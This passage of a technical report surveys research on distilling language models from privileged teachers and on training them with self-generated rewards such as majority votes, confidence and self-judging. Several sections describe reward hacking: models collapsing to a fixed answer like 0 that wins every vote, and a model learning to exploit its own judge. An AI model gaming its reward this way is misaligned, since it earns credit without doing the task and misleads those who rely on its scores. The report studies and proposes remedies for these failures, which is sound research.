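The loss at this position is about 0.82. The update makes "search" more likely even if the student wrote "answer" and failed the task. Distillation provides a signal at every token of a single failed attempt, whereas GRPO provides none when every attempt in a group fails.

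Many implementations cap each term of the inner sum, often at 0.05, so that no single token dominates. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) show in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* that the cap can reverse the update. In the example, the terms for "search" and "open" exceed 0.05, so they stop contributing to the gradient, and the remaining term makes "answer" slightly more likely. In the paper's runs, the cap affected about 30% of tokens.

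### pi-Distill and LEAP

Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, wanted to learn from frontier agents that show their actions but hide their reasoning. They turned successful runs by DeepSeek V3.1 into privileged information, such as a list of its tool calls. Their method, pi-Distill, uses one set of weights for both roles and trains both:

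$$J = \alpha J_{\text{teacher}} + (1 - \alpha) J_{\text{student}}.$$

The teacher generates the attempts. $J_{\text{teacher}}$ rewards it for succeeding and penalises it for producing text to which the student assigns low probability. $J_{\text{student}}$ trains the student to reproduce the successful attempts without the extra information. Training the teacher matters because small models don't always use the extra information well, and some of it initially lowered their scores.

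The table gives success rates for Qwen3-8B without privileged information at test time, using the best type of information for each method.

| Training | Travel Planner | τ-Bench retail |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 27.5% | 23.9% |
| Fine-tuning on DeepSeek's full reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 32.3% | 29.1% |
| On-policy self-distillation with a task reward | 37.5% | 27.3% |
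| pi-Distill, $\alpha = 0$ | 40.7% | 31.1% |
| pi-Distill, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 41.1% | 30.6% |
| pi-Distill, $\alpha = 1$ | 44.1% | 29.7% |

No value of $\alpha$ was best in every case. With $\alpha = 1$, the teacher sometimes learned to ignore the information and became the same as the student. With $\alpha = 0$, training could fail if the information was not useful from the start. The middle value was the most reliable. Both methods also used a task reward, so these results do not show what imitation achieves alone.

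*Better Than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2025) describes LEAP, which uses an expert that sees the environment's hidden state, such as where the mug is in ALFWorld. The student attempts tasks, and the expert reads the failed attempts and writes a better reason and action for the steps that need them. Fine-tuning on these corrections produces a new student, and the cycle repeats. As with the separate supervision of harness decisions, the model learns to write the judgement as well as the action.

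With GPT-4o as the expert, LEAP raised Llama 3 8B from 65.7% to 91.8% on new ALFWorld tasks. GPT-4o scored 65.7% without the hidden state. Llama 3 8B also improved without a stronger expert, reaching 82.1% with a privileged version of itself as the expert.

The expert is instructed not to reveal the hidden state. It may say that phones are more often on desks than in drawers, but not that this phone is on desk 3. Choudhury and Sodhi varied how much the corrections relied on the hidden state. The success rate was 73.1% when they relied on it least, 91.0% when they relied on it moderately and 5.2% when they relied on it most.

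### The imitation gap

Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors, with equal probability. Opening the right door earns 1 point and opening the wrong one loses 1. The agent can first look through a window, which deducts 0.1 points. An agent that looks and then opens the right door earns 0.9 points.

The teacher is given the prize's location, so it opens the correct door without looking first. The student is not given the location. Across many games, the teacher opens the left door half the time and the right door half the time, so the student can match it most closely by picking a door at random, which earns 0 on average. If the student sometimes looks first, the update makes looking rarer, because the teacher gives that action a probability of zero.

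Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between the teacher's behaviour and what the student can learn by copying it the imitation gap. If $z$ is what the student sees and $R$ is the hidden information, the student that minimises the loss is the average of the teachers it might be copying:

$$p^*(a \mid z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, p_T(a \mid z, R) \mid z \,\right].$$

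Hossain and colleagues prove the same result for on-policy self-distillation. The remaining loss equals the mutual information between the teacher's action and the hidden information. In the two-door game, this loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, and further training cannot reduce it.

Even a teacher that would always succeed may teach the student nothing. *PAST* (2026) gives an example in which the student writes random zeros and ones and succeeds only if they are all the same. The teacher can see the last digit of the student's attempt and would always succeed by repeating it. But that digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so on average the teacher recommends each digit half the time at every position, and the student already writes them equally often.

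A reward can correct this, because the agent will discover that looking earns it more points. Weihs and colleagues warn that imitation followed by reinforcement learning can still do worse than reinforcement learning alone, because the agent first has to unlearn its confidence. Their method, ADVISOR, trains a helper to predict the teacher's action from the student's view. The student imitates the teacher where the helper predicts well and learns mainly from reward elsewhere. ADVISOR outperformed imitation, reinforcement learning and fixed combinations of the two on tasks in simulated worlds.

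### Agents with general guidance

The imitation gap should be small if the student can infer from its own observations how to act on the teacher's extra information. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (Gao, Zou and Marttinen, 2026) gave the teacher general guidance of this kind, covering strategies, advice on tools and common mistakes. It also varied whether the student or the teacher wrote the earlier steps of a run, and which of them wrote the current action. The teacher supplied the target probabilities in every case. The table gives success rates for Qwen3-8B without guidance.

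| Earlier steps | Current action | ToolQA | OfficeBench | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 17.2% | 7.0% | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Teacher | Teacher | 81.7% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 70.2% |
| Student | Teacher | 81.1% | 74.8% | 71.7% | 73.3% |
| Teacher | Student | 79.8% | 71.7% | 69.3% | 69.1% |
| Student | Student | 74.5% | 65.9% | 60.8% | 58.9% |

All four versions improved greatly. The teacher and student started as the same model, with thinking turned off, and initially differed only in that the teacher saw the guidance, so the guidance probably caused the gains.

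Standard on-policy self-distillation, in the last row, was the weakest version for all three models tested. The student's earlier steps are useful because they contain mistakes for the teacher to correct. At least 83% of the student's histories contained an uncorrected error, compared with at most 19% of the teacher's. But if the student has also begun the current action badly, the teacher can only continue it. When the teacher had to complete an operation the student had half written, the share of appropriate continuations fell from 80.2% to 56.2%. LEAP avoids this problem because its expert rewrites the whole action. Mixing in some fully student-written data still helped, especially late in training.

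### Thinking models with worked solutions

The results are much worse for thinking models, which reason at length before they answer, when the teacher sees a worked solution. Robert and Qader report losses of up to 17% in relative terms. The figure comes from Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, who trained five such models on mathematics problems and tested them on three competitions. All five got worse. The largest loss was 6.4 points, by Qwen3-1.7B, and the smallest was 0.8. Further runs with Qwen3-1.7B separated the effect of the solution from the effect of distillation:

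| Teacher for Qwen3-1.7B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, problem only | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B with the solution | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B with the solution | 30.8% |

The larger teacher helped when it didn't see the solution, but the same teacher did harm when it was shown the solution. The losses appeared when models could write 32,000 tokens or more. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as before or better, because they had learned to write shorter answers. Showing the teacher only the final answer did less damage than showing it the full solution.

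Kaur and colleagues suggest that a teacher with the solution doesn't need to reconsider its steps, so it gives low probability to words such as "wait" and "but", where the student might catch a mistake. Checking plays the same role here as looking does in the two-door game. After training with the informed 8B teacher, the student wrote "wait" 2.54 times per 1,000 tokens, down from 3.85. Kaur and colleagues do not claim that this decrease caused the drop in accuracy.

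Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, found evidence against such a simple explanation. The teacher also discouraged these words when the student trained on short, direct answers, yet that training improved accuracy. Reducing the loss on these words barely changed how often the student used them. Changing the kind of attempt the student wrote reversed the result. With the same problems and solutions, training on direct answers helped, while training on long thinking attempts did harm.

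### Full solutions, hints and no extra information

Zhang, Chow and colleagues also tested whether a fuller explanation teaches more. They wrote six versions of the teacher's extra text for each of 5,319 problems, ranging from the answer alone to a complete reasoning trace of about 4,900 tokens. All six gave the same answer. A control teacher saw only the problem. These are Qwen3-1.7B's gains on held-out problems after 100 updates:

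| What the teacher saw | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Problem only | 1.80 |
| A wrong answer | 1.67 |
| Answer only | 2.41 |
| Polished solution | 3.10 |
| Full reasoning trace | 2.38 |

More than half of the best gain was achieved without extra information. The polished solution's lead of 1.30 points over the control was not significant after correction for the six comparisons. For another model, SmolLM3-3B, the full trace added a clearer 2.0 points after 50 updates. After 100 updates, however, every version tested scored below the untrained model.

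A teacher given only the problem can still help because, in many of these experiments, the teacher is in thinking mode and the student is not. The student learns to answer more as it would in thinking mode. Hossain and colleagues traced 55% of the initial difference between a 1.7B teacher and student to the thinking-mode format, and 30% to the content of the solution.

Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, found that showing the teacher the solution can even produce a worse student. When tested without thinking, students whose teacher saw only the problem beat those whose teacher also saw the solution by 15.2 points at 4B and 8.6 at 8B. Seeing the solution did help the 8B model solve problems, raising its success rate from 0% to 58.6% on those it had failed in all 12 earlier attempts. But when asked whether a partial attempt was correct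 so far, teachers that saw the solution recognised at most 25.5% of the attempts that contained an error.

In *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Shrestha and Tessier (2026) turned thinking off for the teacher too. Qwen3-8B's average score on four mathematics tests rose from 35.6% to 59.5% when the teacher saw the right solution, and to 67.6% when it saw the solution to a different problem. So gains this large can occur even when the student learns nothing from the solution to its own problem.

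Abstract hints sometimes work better than full solutions. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a full solution with a named strategy, a way of framing the problem, the problem's category and the bare answer. They averaged the scores over three competitions, using the best checkpoint for each.

| Model | Solution | Strategy | Framing | Category | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
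| 1.7B | 43.89 | 40.83 | 42.78 | 43.61 | 42.13 |
| 4B | 63.43 | 64.07 | 64.81 | 64.63 | 63.61 |
| 8B | 66.67 | 68.24 | 66.85 | 67.22 | 66.76 |

Students whose teacher saw the best hint outscored those whose teacher saw the solution by 1.4 points at 4B and 1.6 points at 8B. The smallest model did best when its teacher saw the solution. These results come from single runs, though the framing and category hints also beat the solution on average over three runs at the two larger sizes.

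Robert and Qader propose that privileged information is safe if the student could reconstruct it at test time, and they rank the bare answer as the riskiest kind. The first claim fits the results for agents, but the ranking fits less well. Kaur and colleagues found the bare answer less harmful than the full solution, and Tian and colleagues found the two nearly equal in 4B and 8B models.

### Remedies

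Purified OPSD is meant to remove the part of the teacher's signal that comes from the solution alone. A second teacher is given the solution but not the problem, and the method discounts whatever that teacher would also predict. In Qiu and Agarwal's tests with thinking models, standard training left the models 1.9 to 3.6 points below the untrained model after 100 updates, while the purified version left them 0.7 to 1.9 points above it. The teacher and student were copies of the same model, both in thinking mode, so a teacher without the solution would have produced no update. The purified version's gain is therefore the best evidence that a worked solution can teach a thinking model something.

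*Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026) blends two teachers, one that sees the first half of the solution and one that sees all of it:

$$q = p_{\text{half}} + 0.6\,(p_{\text{full}} - p_{\text{half}}).$$

The student therefore follows only part of the advice that depends on the rest of the solution. According to Robert and Qader, this reduced the use of shortcuts by more than 20%. They also describe a method that adjusts how much of the solution the teacher sees as the student improves, with gains of 0.95 to 2.33 points.

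OASIS, from Hossain and colleagues, trains the student to imitate the teacher only on attempts that reach the right answer. It excludes failed attempts because the teacher's advantage on them depends on information the student will never have. To measure that advantage, the researchers cut off a 1.7B student's attempts partway and let either the student or the informed teacher finish them. On attempts that had originally failed, the teacher reached the right answer 77% of the time and the student 37%. On attempts that had succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. The teacher sees another of the student's attempts instead of a written solution.

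| Gain over the untrained model (points) | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard on-policy self-distillation | 3.05 | 1.98 | 0.14 |
| OASIS | 3.64 | 3.84 | 3.19 |

OASIS needs more compute because it samples eight attempts for each candidate problem. It also needs the correct final answers, though other work uses majority-vote labels from the model itself. Robert and Qader cite a contrary finding by Armandpour and colleagues that distillation helps mainly on failed attempts. Both findings could be true if failed attempts have more to correct, but the student can use a correction only when it could have found the reason for it.

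For an agent, the safer design gives the teacher general guidance and has it write whole actions from the student's own histories. A team should also train a second student using the same teacher without the privileged information. If both students improve equally, the privileged information didn't help.

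## Replacing outside rewards with the model's own judgement

Most of the training described so far used some outside information about success, such as a task reward or a teacher that had seen the solution. Without that feedback, the model can keep training only if something in its own output can replace the reward. Nearly all the evidence on such self-rewards comes from maths and science questions that the model answers in a single reply, and none of the experiments below trains agents that work over many steps.

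### Votes, confidence and self-judging

The most common self-reward is a majority vote. The model answers the same question several times, software extracts the final answers, and each attempt earns 1 if it gives the most common answer and 0 if it does not:

$$r(y) = \mathbf{1}\left[\mathrm{ans}(y) = \mathrm{majority}(y_1, \dots, y_N)\right].$$

GRPO or a similar method then trains on these rewards as if they came from an answer key. The vote is useful if a model tends to make different mistakes but reach the same right answer. Voting also requires answers that software can compare. Two correct explanations of the repository agent's timeout would rarely match word for word, so software would have to group them by meaning before counting them.

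Confidence rewards need no comparison between answers. They use the probabilities that the model assigns to its own tokens. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, review several of them. Self-certainty measures how far each next-token distribution is from the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token the same probability:

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

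Other versions reward low entropy, meaning little uncertainty about the next token, or a high probability for the whole answer.

The model can also be prompted to judge whether its own solution is correct, and its verdict becomes the reward. He et al. classify this as an external reward, alongside compilers and proof checkers, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. This report counts it as a self-reward because the verdict comes from the model being trained. Unlike a compiler, this judge changes with every training update.

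### How a vote strengthens itself

Suppose a model gives one wrong answer to a question 45% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time, and various other answers 20% of the time. With enough samples, the wrong answer wins the vote. If training maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current model, the best new probability for each answer is

$$p'(a) = \frac{p(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{\sum_b p(b)\,e^{r(b)/\beta}},$$

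where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 1$, a round of training multiplies the winner's weight by $e \approx 2.72$ and leaves the other weights alone. The new total is $0.45 \times 2.72 + 0.35 + 0.20 \approx 1.77$, and dividing by it gives the next column of the table.

| Answer | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, but most common | 45% | 69% | 86% |
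| Right | 35% | 20% | 9% |
| All others | 20% | 11% | 5% |

The calculation does not depend on the leading answer being wrong. A right answer that started at 45% would also have reached 86%.

He and colleagues prove that the leading answer's probability approaches 1 if the same answer keeps winning and each update raises its share. They extend the analysis to the confidence rewards and call the shared mechanism sharpening, because training concentrates probability on answers the model already preferred. In practice, each round takes only one gradient step, which makes part of the full update, so probability concentrates more slowly than in the table.

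### Early gains and later collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the majority vote among 32 of its own answers to each question. They compared it with the same model trained on true answers, testing both on three held-out sets of competition problems. When the training questions came from MATH (12,000 problems) or past AIME competitions (919 problems), the two models reached about the same peak score. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, the self-rewarded model matched the other model's scores at first. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the other model's final score, and then got much worse, while the model trained on true answers kept improving.

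The self-rewarded model's self-reward and its distance from its starting point both jumped just as its held-out accuracy collapsed. Its replies had become nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this is an optimal solution to the task they had set, since answers that are always the same always agree with each other. The same thing happened on MATH when training continued for more than two passes through the data.

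Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, give two examples from another collapsed model. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,024 science questions with majority-vote rewards. It improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, when asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about a spinning wheel, it derived the right formula for the maximum speed and again answered 0. Every sampled answer was 0, so the model earned the full reward. In these two cases, it could still do the science but had stopped using its reasoning to choose the answer.

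Of the models Rahman and colleagues tested, majority voting helped only the maths-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which improved on both maths and science. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting, after only about 200 steps for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on maths. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at maths with both rewards, even as its training reward rose.

Rahman and colleagues trained the 3B Llama base model on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on solutions with full reasoning. Majority-vote training then improved the model substantially, but not when the fine-tuning used the same problems without the reasoning.

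He and colleagues compared five self-rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using the DAPO problems, and found that they failed in different ways.

| Self-reward | How the model got worse |
|---|---|
| Majority vote; self-certainty | Gradually, with no collapse in the first pass through the data |
| Probability of the whole answer | Answers became very short, because every extra token lowers the product |
| Two entropy-based rewards, averaged over tokens | Answers filled up with repeated text, which is easy to predict |

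They also varied the sampling temperature, the batch size for each update, the number of answers per question and the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Performance eventually got worse under nearly every setting, and the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Self-certainty was one of the slower rewards to fail here, although it failed everywhere Rahman and colleagues tried it. Part of the difference may be because He and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each reward.

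How long a model lasts before it collapses may help predict how much it would gain from ordinary training with true answers. He et al. define the Model Collapse Step as the first training step at which fewer than 1% of the self-rewards match the rewards that true answers would give. Among seven models from three families, those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training. Finding the step for all seven took an estimated 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for full training runs. The correlation may partly reflect a difference between two groups, because three models collapsed by step 22 and the other four lasted beyond step 110. He et al. describe the test as needing no labels, which is true of the training but not of finding the collapse step. That requires at least some labelled questions, because the definition compares self-rewards with true rewards.

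### Why wrong votes can do little harm

Training on majority votes does more than enlarge each question's existing majority. TTRL, an earlier majority-vote method, raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers on the MATH-500 test from 66.4% to 85.2%. If training had only enlarged existing majorities, the majority answers and their accuracy would have stayed the same.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, cite this result and argue that the batch matters more than the single question. Training adds up the gradients from many questions and makes one change to weights that all of them share. For two Qwen3 models, with batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient caused less than 0.4% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own question, and it does damage only if the wrong labels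 on many questions push the weights in the same direction.

Let $B$ be the number of questions in a batch and $\varepsilon$ the share with a wrong majority. Let $R$ be the size of the misdirected part of the update relative to the update that true labels would give. Wilson and colleagues show that

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\rho_e}{1 + (B-1)\rho_g}.$$

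Here $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of the error and the true-label gradient for a single question. The alignment $\rho_e$ measures how closely the errors on different questions point in the same direction, and $\rho_g$ measures the same for the true-label gradients.

In one example, 40% of the majority answers are wrong, $s_e = s_g$, and $\rho_g = 0.022$, which is close to a measured value. If the errors have no common direction, $\rho_e = 0$ and $R$ is about 0.25 for a batch of 256 questions. It falls to 0.13 with 1,024 questions and keeps falling as the batch grows. If the errors are as aligned as the true-label gradients, the same 40% error rate gives an $R$ of 0.44 at 256 questions, and $R$ never drops below 0.40 however large the batch.

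To test this, Wilson and colleagues calculated the updates that different rewards would produce from the same responses. The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base before any training. A cosine of 1 means the expected update points the same way as the update from true labels. Values slightly above 1 come from sampling error.

| Reward | Responses with a wrong reward | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
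| True labels, flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True labels, flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| True labels, flipped by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Self-certainty | – | 0.902 |

The length rule marks the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. Flipping labels by this rule nearly destroyed the direction, while flipping the same number at random did it no measurable harm. Majority voting gave a cosine of 1 within error on all five models tested, which came from two families. Confidence rewards did worse because they favour one kind of response on every question.

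Wilson and colleagues also trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same questions, one with votes and one with true labels. Among the hardest MATH-500 problems, which neither run had trained on, the starting model's majority answer was wrong on 66. After 20 steps of training on votes, the majority answer was correct on 13 of these, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would produce. The model had evidently learned something from questions with correct votes that it could use on others.

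Training on true labels still improved the model more than training on votes. On all of MATH-500, single-attempt accuracy rose by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with true labels. The accuracy of the majority answer among 64 attempts rose by only 2.6 points with votes, compared with 9.9 with true labels. Training on votes mostly made the model give its majority answer more reliably.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

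The sharpening account describes how training changes a model's answers to one question when nothing else affects them, and the main experiment behind it comes close to that situation. In that experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. The model's most likely answer went from wrong to right on only two problems and from right to wrong on one. With one question per batch, no other question's reward affects the update, so Wilson and colleagues would expect the same result.

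Another experiment by He and colleagues supports the view that training on some questions affects the model's answers to others. They trained the model separately on six problems for which the reward mostly favoured wrong answers. The model then correctly answered two unrelated problems that it had been getting wrong.

Sharpening alone also doesn't explain the collapse. If the majority answer to each question never changed, a model's accuracy would move towards the share of questions on which its initial majority answer was right. For Qwen3-4B-Base on the hardest MATH-500 problems, accuracy would rise from 18.5% (single attempts) to about 50% (the majority of 64 attempts). Accuracy can collapse only if the majority answers get worse. This happened to the model that answered 0, which can't have started with 0 as its majority answer to every science question.

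When the same answer wins on every question, many questions push the weights towards writing it, which is an extreme case of a shared error. The collapse therefore looks like the failure that Wilson and colleagues predict when errors line up. This is an inference, since neither group measured how closely errors lined up while a model was collapsing.

Their measurements also cover only early training, since their runs lasted 26 steps of 256 questions, or about 6,700 questions. Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked on DAPO after 6,400 to 9,600 questions, spread over many more updates. Even in the short runs, the errors from different steps were slightly aligned (average cosine 0.03) and added up a little faster than random errors would. Agreement at the start may not last. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which has a cosine of 0.997 in the table, is also the model that He and colleagues trained on majority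 votes until it collapsed.

So the two accounts mostly describe different stages. The model improves while wrong votes differ from question to question, because their effects largely cancel out. Once it learns an answer or habit that wins votes across questions, the effects of those wrong votes accumulate.

The accounts disagree about whether to repeat questions. Wilson et al. expect errors to accumulate when a model returns to the same questions, and recommend fresh and varied ones. He et al. found that very small sets were the safest, even after hundreds of repetitions. This is probably because GRPO learns nothing more from a question once all the model's answers to it agree. A small set soon reaches that point, so training nearly stops before the model can find a shortcut that works everywhere.

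### Delaying the collapse

The simplest protection is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, with their true answers. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so this small sample was enough to choose a stopping point. This method brings back a little outside feedback, but only to decide when to stop. It preserves the early gain but allows no further improvement.

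A team with no labels could watch for the self-reward and the distance from the starting model to jump at the same time. It could also count how often the same final answer wins on unrelated questions, which would have exposed the model that answered 0.

Keeping the labels constant removes the shortcut. Shafayat and colleagues had the starting model vote once on every question and used those answers as labels throughout training, so the trained model could no longer raise its reward by settling on a different answer. Training was much more stable than with fresh votes, and the results were comparable.

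In a related test of how many fixed errors a model can tolerate, Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the true answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on maths and science when up to 70% of the labels were wrong, whereas Llama models got worse from about 50%. This fits the idea that wrong labels do less damage when they differ between questions, although the damage evidently depends on the model too.

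Fixed labels become less useful as the model changes. After 20 steps of training, Wilson and colleagues compared current votes with votes from the starting model on the same responses. Their accuracy was almost equal: the majority was right on 35% of questions with the current votes and 33% with the old ones. But the current votes delivered 98% of the useful part of the update, compared with only 63% for the old ones.

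Training on easier questions also helps prevent collapse. Shafayat and colleagues kept only the third of the DAPO problems on which the starting model's answers agreed most, which requires no labels. The model did not collapse in three passes through this subset, and it reached about the same accuracy as a model trained with true answers on the full set. The approach needs enough questions that the model can already mostly answer, so it may be harder to use for learning something new.

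### Small test sets

Self-rewards are safest when a model trains on the few questions it is about to answer. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base using majority votes as rewards, on sets of 32 to 16,384 questions, for 600 updates each. The model remained stable with 128 questions or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. Training on the 40 problems of the AMC 2023 competition raised its accuracy on those problems and on AIME 2024.

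They then chose 32 questions on which nearly all of the model's initial majority answers were wrong. The model became more confident in its wrong answers, as sharpening predicts, but its scores on AMC and AIME still rose. The weights changed only slightly. In the main experiment, 600 updates on 32 questions changed the model's distribution about half as much as training on 512 questions.

Shafayat and colleagues, however, trained on test questions in the same way and found only a small gain over taking the untrained model's majority answer. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the gains soon levelled off as the model's answers to each question came to agree. A team that needs answers to a fixed set of questions could therefore try majority voting first and skip the training. Training mainly helps if the model will later have to answer in a single attempt. To keep improving, the model would need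 new questions, from users or from itself, and a large supply of them brings back the risk of collapse.

### Rewarding consistent reasoning

A model's reasoning can show that its final answer is wrong, as when it works out 68.4 grams and then answers 0. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoVo, a reward based on this kind of evidence. CoVo splits each solution into steps and, after each step, measures how probable the model considers every final answer that appeared among its samples. Consistency is the share of steps at which the solution's own answer is the most probable. Volatility is the position of the last step at which another answer was more probable, as a fraction of the solution's length. Correct solutions tended to settle on their own answer early, while incorrect ones switched between answers for longer.

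For a group of $G$ solutions with the same final answer, the main part of the reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{G}\left\| \sum_{i=1}^{G} \mathrm{Con}_i \,\big(\cos \mathrm{Vol}_i,\ \sin \mathrm{Vol}_i\big) \right\|.$$

A second part rewards less predictable reasoning, to keep the model exploring. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 51.2% on MATH-500 when trained this way without labels, compared with 51.8% when trained using GRPO with true answers. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 68.2%, slightly more than with GRPO.

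The formula doesn't quite match its description, because the length of the summed vector depends on how much the volatilities differ, not on how high they are. If every solution in a group has a consistency of 0.7, the reward is 0.7 whether their volatilities are all 0.3 or all 0.9. The reward therefore penalises a group whose solutions settle at different times, but not one whose solutions all settle equally late.

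CoVo also cannot detect a complete collapse. It compares only answers the model has sampled, so if every sample ends in 0, 0 is the most probable candidate at every step and consistency is perfect. It could discourage the model from always answering 0 earlier, while some samples still give other answers. The reported scores show that CoVo can match training with labels, but not that it prevents collapse in long runs.

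### Checking answers instead of counting them

Voting favours the most common answer, whereas checking each answer can favour a correct one that only a few attempts found. He et al. tested self-judging on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles, using each model's own verdicts as the reward. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model learned to exploit its own judge. Their accuracy then recovered to just over 50%, while the true success rate kept rising. Both models did much better with this reward than with an entropy reward.

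The judge's reliability depended on how well the model followed instructions. The base 1.7B model learned with only one of two judging prompts, while the instruction-tuned version learned with both and rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. Countdown is also a favourable test because checking a solution takes one line of arithmetic. Tsui found that models often miss errors in their own replies, so a self-judge may be much less reliable on longer work.

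Tools can make the check more reliable. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) keeps the majority vote but gives more weight to answers that pass a check. A language model turns each solution into a short Python program, and an interpreter runs it. If the output matches the solution's final answer, that solution gets $\omega$ votes instead of one. The answer with the most votes becomes the training label.

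In the earlier example, 20 attempts might give the wrong answer nine times, the right one seven times and other answers four times. Suppose that four of the right attempts and one of the wrong ones pass the check, and that $\omega = 3$. The right answer now gets $3 + 4 \times 3 = 15$ votes and the wrong one $8 + 3 = 11$, so the feedback loop strengthens the right answer.

Liao and colleagues compared this with TTRL, training each model directly on the test questions. The table gives the average accuracy of a single attempt.

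| Model and test | Before training | Plain vote | Tool-checked vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 7.7% | 15.8% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 32.7% | 73.0% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 0.0% | 36.4% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 50.4% | 88.4% | 89.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 6.0% | 13.3% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 43.9% | 61.6% | 63.3% |

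The gains were larger on AIME, where wrong majorities are more common. On MATH-500 they were no larger than the variation between runs. Plain voting is least likely to collapse on small test sets like these, so the results do not show whether tool checks would prevent collapse during long training on many questions.

The interpreter's output is outside feedback, even though no person supplied an answer. Its value depends on the program, which can confirm a wrong answer if the language model copies a mistaken assumption from the solution into it. Answers that don't pass the check also keep one vote each, so if every attempt answered 0 and none passed, 0 would still win. A team training on a large set of questions could avoid this by giving no reward when no answer passes.

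For the repository agent, the closest equivalent would be to run the code, for example by forcing a connection to time out and comparing the result with the agent's explanation. Such a check is a better basis for long training than agreement among the agent's answers. If no such check is possible, the team should keep a small labelled set and stop training when accuracy on it starts to fall.

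## Letting the agent choose what to practise and explore

An agent that rewards itself still needs something to practise on, and people normally choose the tasks and environments. Researchers have tried two ways of letting the agent choose. In self-play, the model invents tasks and trains on them. In reward-free exploration, the agent studies a new environment before anyone gives it a task, and writes down what it finds.

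### How a self-play loop works

In self-play, a proposer writes tasks, a solver attempts them, and a verifier supplies the training signal. The names for these three roles come from *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026). In *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the proposer and solver start as copies of one base model, and the verifier is a majority vote among the solver's answers.

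Each round has two halves. First, GRPO trains the proposer while the solver stays fixed. The solver answers each proposed question several times, and the question earns

$$r(q) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| - \lambda\frac{|C|}{B}\right),$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of answers that match the most common one, $|C|$ is the number of questions in the batch with similar wording, $B$ is the size of the batch and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty for repetition. If five of ten answers agree, the question earns 1 before the penalty. If nine agree, it earns 0.2. Then the proposer stays fixed and writes a new set of questions. Software keeps those with agreement near one-half, and GRPO trains the solver to give the majority answer.

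Three rounds of this raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 42.6 to 49.1 on average over seven mathematics benchmarks, with no questions or answers written by people.

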